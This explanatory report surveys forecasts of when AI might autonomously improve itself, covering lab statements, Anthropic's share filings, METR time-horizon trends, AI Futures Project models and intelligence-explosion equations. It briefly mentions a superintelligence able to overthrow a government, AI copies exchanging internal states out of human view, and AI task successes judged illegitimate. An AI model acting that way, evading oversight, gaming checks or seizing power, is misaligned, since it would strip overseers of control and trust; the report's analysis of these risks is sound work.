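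Anthropic as a company has been vaguer. Its June 2026 essay includes a timeline of how its staff have built models, from writing code on laptops to managing agents that delegate work to other agents. The final step, in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?". Anthropic adds that RSI isn't inevitable but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In September, Huamani and Ortutay noted that the company still hadn't explicitly said how close it was to fully autonomous improvement.

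### The share prospectus

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner (2026) compares the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused largely by AI. Eight days later, on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

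Anthropic had not yet observed the doubling, however. It based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this because a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished, which may be too late for a safety decision. In a safety document dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

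The two judgments are compatible, but outsiders can't check the second. Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner notes that METR lists forecasts for future models among the topics it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. METR says most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

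A doubled pace is also weak evidence that stage three is near, since progress can speed up while people still direct it. Anthropic didn't think Mythos 5.2 was close to being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is more relevant evidence.

### Other companies, leaked remarks and hearsay

Elon Musk said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improves its Grok models, Huamani and Ortutay report. In that remark he described a trend but not how much humans were still involved. The dated predictions from inside the industry come from people at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show what the leaders of Google DeepMind or Meta expect.

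Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects the premise of most of these predictions. According to To Vima, he argues that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence. If he is right, labs will need a different kind of system before AI can do everything human researchers do. But Pachocki argues that AI does not have to match people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous. A system that was poor at, say, understanding the physical world might still be able to run a language-model lab.

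In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to leaked remarks reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. These proposals concern how the race to build more capable AI might end, not when AI will build its successor. Altman had to expect that remarks to a large staff might leak, so they aren't necessarily his private view.

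The shortest timeline is hearsay. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said on a podcast that he thinks people at the labs believe AI could take over its own development, with people out of the loop, "anywhere from 3 to 12 months from now", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Listen* (2026). He recorded the interview in October, so he meant roughly January to October 2027.

Harris didn't say who these people were, how many there were or how likely they thought it was. The podcast's host, Alex Kantrowitz, introduced him as someone who talks to the labs' safety staff "probably more than anybody". This gives him good access, but safety staff may worry more about RSI than their colleagues do. Harris also campaigns for a slowdown. His remark is reasonable evidence that some insiders take a very early date seriously, but not of what a typical researcher expects.

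| Date of claim | Who | Event | When, and how likely | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated research intern | By September 2026 (a target, which OpenAI says it met) | Public statement |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 (a target) | Public statement, repeated in September 2026 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | One generation of AI autonomously builds the next | Possibly within 1–2 years | Public essay |
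| March 2026 | Musk | People gradually become less involved in improving Grok | Already happening | Remark quoted by Huamani and Ortutay |
| First half of 2026 | Clark | AI makes a better version of itself autonomously | By the end of 2028, over 60% | Interview with Axios |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Agents build and train models themselves | "20XX?" | Public essay |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | AI systems increasingly drive their own development | The next few years | Public essay |
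| October 2026 | Altman | Three proposals for developing AI safely | Not a prediction | Staff remarks obtained by The Information |
| October 2026 | Harris, on people at the labs | AI takes over its own development | Possibly within 3–12 months | Hearsay |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI-assisted doubling in the pace of progress | "May imminently" meet the threshold | Filing |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | The same doubling | Threshold met, based on expectations | Filing |

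### Where the claims really disagree

Many of these claims are compatible. Even if OpenAI had its intern in September 2026 and Anthropic doubled its pace of progress in 2027, AI might still be unable to build a successor alone until 2029. The intern belongs in stage two at most. The doubling is a change in speed and could occur in any stage. Clark, Amodei and the insiders Harris describes are talking about stage three.

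OpenAI's automated researcher is harder to classify because the company doesn't plan to remove people altogether. Pachocki writes that it wants to build the researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI could therefore meet its March 2028 target while deliberately keeping people in charge. Clark's prediction would come true only if someone built a system that didn't need them.

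The differences in how people express a date matter too. Suppose Clark's 60% were spread evenly over the 30 months from July 2026 to December 2028, or two percentage points a month. He would then put the chance of a self-built successor by the end of March 2028 at 42%. So he could consider success by OpenAI's deadline less likely than not, even if both companies meant the same thing, without disagreeing with anyone at OpenAI who regards that deadline as ambitious. (His own estimate is unlikely to be spread so evenly, since he expects progress to accelerate.)

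Amodei and Clark don't clearly disagree either. Amodei described a date that might prove right, while Clark gave a later date by which he thinks success is more likely than not, so one person could hold both views.

If the insiders in Harris's account consider RSI likely by October 2027, they disagree with Clark, whose estimate leaves up to a 40% chance that it still won't have happened 14 months later. LeCun disagrees much more with both, because he doubts that the current approach can achieve RSI at all.

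### The companies can change the dates

All of these dates rest on assumptions about how fast the companies choose to go. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. Amodei had become convinced of this partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. He added that progress would still seem fast even at the slower pace.

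Amodei argued in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay.

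Pausing general release does little to delay RSI, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model for its own research. Delaying training has a larger effect, because it postpones both the model and any work the company's researchers would have done with it.

Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research that makes later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this as far too little in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). In his hypothetical, RSI takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waiting periods would add at most 84 days, and probably fewer, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and "a first small step".

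The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than Amodei, who considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If governments paused research, even a well-judged prediction that AI will build its own successor in 2028 could be years too early.

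### What the companies gain and risk

Predicting an early date can help a company raise money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that "closing the loop", or RSI, is Anthropic's core business plan. On this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve RSI. Investors who accept that argument will pay more for the shares if they believe success is near. Companies have a similar incentive when recruiting, because ambitious researchers may want to join the lab they think will get there first.

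The timing of Anthropic's warnings has added to the suspicion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its share filing. By 5 June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) had reported the company's call for labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Futurism pointed out that an industry-wide halt at that point would cement the lead of Anthropic, which was valued at $1 trillion.

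Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the June essay a "bait and switch". He argued that Anthropic had raised the fear of losing control of AI but had shown only faster coding under human control. Marcus was right that this evidence came from stage two at most. But Anthropic said plainly in the essay that it hadn't achieved RSI, and faster coding can still be a step towards it. Axios described an earlier Anthropic research agenda as partly a "positioning play", but maintained that this didn't make the company's admission about RSI any less real.

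A date two or three years away is especially convenient for a company that wants attention now, because it is close enough to interest investors but nobody can show it was wrong until after they have bought shares. OpenAI deserves some credit for its intern target, which was fairly clearly defined and came due in less than a year.

Legal filings create different incentives, because investors can sue a company if its registration statement contains a materially false or misleading claim or omits something important. This discourages exaggeration, but it also encourages lawyers to list every serious danger they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks these risks are.

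The November amendments are more informative because they are specific. A warning that something may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened, which might explain why Anthropic twice replaced a possibility with a statement of fact. American law gives listed companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but not for forecasts made in a first public share offering. Anthropic therefore has good reason to say less about dates in its prospectus than Clark does in an interview.

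Many lab employees have joined calls for a slowdown, even though these seem to run against their companies' commercial interests. In July 2026 nearly 1,300 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other labs signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to ChinaTechNews. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Sceptics suspect such an effort could restrict who gets access to powerful AI.

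A company risks much less by calling for a slowdown that binds everyone than by slowing down alone. When the investor David Sacks argued that the labs were free to stop by themselves, Harris replied that customers would move to a rival. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as ruling out most forms of slowdown unless the whole industry took part. Anthropic's November pause went somewhat further. Holding back finished models can lose a company sales immediately, so the pause is stronger evidence than an essay that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings.

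Pachocki's essay is also hard to dismiss as advertising, because he writes that no lab, including his own, has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet his strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is then to build more of it. The argument also allows OpenAI to keep building the models it sells, whatever Pachocki's motives.

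## What do forecasters outside the labs expect, and how are their dates derived?

In November 2026, forecasters outside the labs moved their dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, while several other forecasters put the chance of that below half. Most of the dates come from extending a measured trend until it reaches a level the forecaster considers high enough, and that level is largely a guess.

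### Extending the time-horizon trend

The best-known trend is the growth in METR's time horizon. At a 50% success rate, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

Suppose we want to know when AI will manage a task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Four doublings would take the time horizon from 12 hours to 192, so the answer is slightly under four. In general, the wait is

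T = d × log₂(H / h)

Here h is the present time horizon, H is the target horizon, and d is the doubling time. With h at 12 and H at 167, the logarithm is 3.8. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches the target about 15 months after early 2026, in spring 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it takes about 27 months and reaches the target in spring 2028.

Both doubling times have some support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but the pace picked up within that period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit to models released since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. That interval puts the month-long task 13 to 20 months away.

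*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of the labs' computing budgets. A lab can quickly increase the computing it uses for reinforcement learning while that share is small, but once the share is large, further increases depend mostly on a bigger total budget.

Errors in the starting point matter much less. METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and later corrected it to about 12. At the faster pace, the correction moves the projected date for month-long tasks back by about a month.

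### What the calculation leaves out

A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work. If a project requires ten tasks in a row and any uncorrected failure ruins it, an AI that succeeds at each task half the time will complete about one project in 1,000. At 80% it will complete about one in nine.

The 80% time horizon is much shorter than the 50% one. It reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A working month is 5.8 doublings from there, which takes 23 months at the faster pace and 41 at the slower one, so the dates move to spring 2028 and late summer 2029. The gap doesn't seem to be closing as models improve, since the two time horizons have grown at similar rates.

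The tests also favour work that a program can score. The people who maintain the software rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, often because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Automatic scores can also be wrong about whether the AI did the task at all. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

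METR is running out of tasks that are long enough, so forecasters are extending its time-horizon trend from a point that it can hardly measure. The tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). The newer set has 31 longer tasks, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR also has limited capacity and may skip some models, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. By October 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

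Even if AI could reliably complete month-long test tasks, that wouldn't show it could run a research programme, because each task comes with a goal already set. In the same 2025 post, Greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, full automation of AI research probably wouldn't follow by then.

The right level may be a working year instead of a month. That would add 3.6 doublings, or another 14 to 25 months, which is almost as long as the original wait. METR's data gives no basis for choosing between the two levels.

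### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project originally relied on the time horizon but now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be long enough to automate coding.

Their first milestone is the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of their method assumes that the benefit of AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. (A speed-up of one means that AI doesn't help at all.) The wait is then

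T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present speed-up and U is the speed-up an automated coder would provide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the most bullish of the three, estimated in August that u was 2, U was 20 and the doubling time was five months. The benefit (the speed-up minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028.

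The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is very hard to measure. Kokotajlo put its lower bound at 1.04, based on METR's troubled second trial with developers. If that were right and the other figures stayed the same, the wait would be about 44 months, until spring 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about three and a half months instead of five, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

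The full model also lets AI speed up its own development. It expresses progress as effective compute, which counts better methods as though they were extra training compute. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Estimate how fast effective compute is growing from chips, staff and better methods.
2. Estimate how much of it the automated coder needs, using the coding speed-up, the time horizon or the leading company's revenue as a guide.
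3. As AI takes over more coding and gets better at choosing experiments, raise the rate at which methods improve, which brings later milestones closer.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different assumptions, and count how often each milestone arrives by each date.

The model's next main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. People could still improve the company's research, so this milestone falls just short of stage three. The last milestone before superintelligence is an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

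In August the forecasters began to account for the time needed to train a new model before its better methods take effect, which made very fast take-offs less likely in their forecasts. Their dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause would not prove the dates wrong.

Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date for the automated coder from the speed-up, the time horizon and revenue. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because he chose the assumptions for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing assumptions. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

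### How its dates have moved

Forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which they considered the most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening, were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and other team members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

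By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder alone was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update moved it only slightly. At that point he saw a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

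They used several methods, which gave these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads or does alone | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
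| Keep only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much in November as METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues kept the rare simulations in which this happened and looked at what came next. But when an observation is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

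The other methods are not very independent of one another either, because several rely on records or staff estimates from Anthropic. A mistake in those could affect most of the table.

Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more compute for experiments as they became more productive, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also doubts that AI makes those researchers seven times as fast, a figure he had used earlier. If it did, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models.

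OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies only about a 1.3-fold speed-up. That seems to understate AI's total benefit, since it counts only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. But it is another reason to doubt the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

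His other objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every other field. METR's evidence is about AI research, so it doesn't show how quickly an automated lab would make that step. The AI Futures Project's dates for it depend on the project's model.

### Where other forecasters disagree

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is among those that have changed the most. He once told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

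AI's results in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. AI systems have solved hundreds of important open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem, though there is little evidence that they can ask profound new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because a lab doesn't need a new theory and mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many of the ideas behind it were known before 2017, and a researcher friend of his argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. A tireless AI that combined known ideas might therefore find a lot that people have missed.

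This is a good argument that AI could make large discoveries without being very original. But the agents in Epoch AI's test also had a clear score to beat, and they found little. Testing a training recipe costs far more than checking most proofs, and the results are noisier.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because such a system lacks basic abilities to learn. His forecast depends on AI researchers, human or artificial, fixing this.

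Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. He works at Google DeepMind, so he isn't outside the labs, but he is much less bullish than many people at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly over whether better AI could keep accelerating research without more chips and outside data.

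Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expects automation to begin soon but is uncertain how much effect it will have. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he expected each leading lab's effective workforce to grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Citing a figure from Amodei, he says labs already make their methods about four times as efficient each year. Ball considers it possible but unlikely that ten times as many researchers would raise this to 40-fold. They might only double it to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold. The same degree of automation could therefore cause an upheaval or go unnoticed by most of the public.

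| Who | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
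| Erdil | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |

Christiano's estimate, reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assumes that nobody slows development down. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz warns that people's dates often refer to different events. For example, an AI could take over a lab's research well before it had any large effect on the physical world. In his view, people who had paid attention to the labs' own statements should have changed their forecasts months before METR's report.

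Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Most expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about how long it would take. People at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

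Lab researchers and academics both have reasons to be biased. Optimists are more likely to join a frontier lab, and the labs need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that people who take an intelligence explosion seriously risk looking like cranks. Lab researchers also have better information about recent progress, which partly explains the difference between the groups.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of RSI. But Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on closely related subjects, and people who think RSI is nonsense may well have ignored the invitation. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but can't be used to estimate what share of AI researchers hold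 each view. They also took place before the rapid progress of 2026.

### Who has been right so far?

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

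Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies had $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

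The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

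*AI 2027* did well, though it predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and by August they put the figure at 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also predicted that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

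This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a forecast merely because it sounds extreme. But it covers only 18 months, during which AI progress sped up, so someone who always predicted the fastest plausible progress would have scored well without understanding why it was happening.

### Why this doesn't settle the dates for autonomous research

Suppose two forecasters both predicted 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, but one thinks a model this good will soon choose its own research projects and the other thinks research judgment will take another ten years. They deserve the same credit for the benchmark prediction, but we can't tell from the score which of them is right about research.

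Revenue has the same limitation. If a million more companies pay for an AI system that fixes software, revenue rises even if the system never produces a good research idea. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by now. So far, AI has progressed rapidly on tests, while change elsewhere has been much slower.

*AI 2027* shows how much a forecast's accuracy can vary between measures. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own early estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmarks and data centres accounted for much of their higher overall score. Yet in November the same forecasters calculated from METR's report that AI's boost to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within months, or one of the estimates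 was badly wrong. In both cases, their success with benchmarks would have been a poor guide to AI's boost to research, the measure that matters most for RSI.

The surprise in mathematics also weakens the sceptics' case. Experts thought AI would need decades to solve famous open problems, so their belief that research judgment is far off deserves less trust. But research judgment is much harder to check than a proof.

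The next two years will test these forecasts more directly, though perhaps not decisively. Erdil puts the chance of no intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 80%, while Kokotajlo puts it under 50%. If there is no explosion by then, the result would favour Erdil, but it would be only modest evidence about who forecasts better. An explosion would favour Kokotajlo more strongly, by at least 2.5 to one.

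## Why might progress speed up sharply once no human is needed?

Work that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up research. Full automation would remove that limit, so progress might speed up sharply. Each better AI would also add to the effort that goes into the next one, even if the lab bought no more chips. This feedback would keep progress accelerating only if new ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly, and published estimates disagree on whether they do.

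### The last human step

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over work that used to fill 90 of them. If AI is ten times as fast as people, that work takes nine days. The other ten days still need people, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI is 100 times as fast, the project still takes 10.9 days. Under Amdahl's law, the project can never become more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI becomes.

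If AI then takes over the remaining work, and does all of it 100 times as fast as people, the project takes one day. Automating the last tenth of the work raises the speed-up from about 9 times to 100 times. The size of this jump depends on how fast the AI is by then. If it were only ten times as fast as people, the speed-up would rise from 5.3 times to 10 times.

The speed-up could also be more gradual. If the human share of the work falls from 10% to 5%, then to 2% and 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20, 50 and 100 times. A lab that automated its last few tasks over two years would see a steep climb instead of a sudden jump.

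Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of human work. A lab that is short of human judgment might get by with less of it, for example by running 50 cheap experiments on a question that a researcher would once have thought through carefully. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula that allows for this. If people must do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

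(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, a human share of 10% limits the speed-up to 10 times, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 raises that limit to about 370 times. The true value is very uncertain, and he allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. But if it is near 0.61, a sharp acceleration could begin while people still do some of the work.

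### More researchers, working faster

Full automation would also greatly increase the number of researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a lab could run the equivalent of 20 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and the estimate divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks. The paper's 22 authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

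This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would leave no compute for its customers. Even if these assumptions made the estimate 100 times too high, the lab would still have 200,000 researchers.

AIs could also work all 168 hours of the week, while a human researcher might work 40. They could share what they learn more easily too. A person who discovers why a training run keeps failing has to explain it to each colleague, but a lab can include the lesson in the next model's training so that every copy has it. Davidson and Houlden also suggest in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that copies might exchange their internal states directly instead of putting their thoughts into words.

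In a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden study what they call a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives the acceleration while the lab's chips stay the same. They start from an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the lab 900 times as much research labour.

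Progress would speed up by much less than 900 times. Copies working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work and must share the same chips for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 5.5, and having 30 times as many copies multiplies it by 2.8, for a total of about 15. Extra speed helps more than extra copies because a single fast researcher doesn't duplicate her own work.

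Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario gave estimates that imply roughly a tenfold speed-up of software progress. When asked about each source of the speed-up separately, they gave answers that imply a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden estimate a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They chose a fairly low median partly because they expect weaker AI to have found many of the easy improvements before people become unnecessary. All of these numbers are estimates rather than measurements, and a survey of five people is weak evidence.

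### The feedback model

The arrival of this workforce would speed up research once. For the pace to keep rising, the workforce's discoveries must enlarge or improve the workforce itself. Forethought and Epoch AI both study this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, which we can think of as the amount of research work one chip can do. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up as effort grows. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they get in one another's way or try the same things.

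The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage improvement from the same effort by about 29%.

While people do the research, better software doesn't produce more researchers. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort E then grows in proportion to A, and if we write E as kA, the equation becomes

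(1/A) · dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The left side is the growth rate of software. It rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too little to the workforce to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. The singular point is the date when A becomes infinite in the model.

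| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings | Singular point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 11% longer | 8.3 years | About a third of the original | None |
| 1.2 | About 7% shorter | 3.7 years | Twice the original | After 7.5 years |
| 2 | About 19% shorter | 2.3 years | Eight times the original | After 2.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. They would take five years at a constant pace, and an r of 1.2 shortens that by only about 15 months. The pace takes almost four years to double. This would be an intelligence explosion, since each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but not a fast take-off. Even an r of 2 doesn't produce a fast take-off from this starting point.

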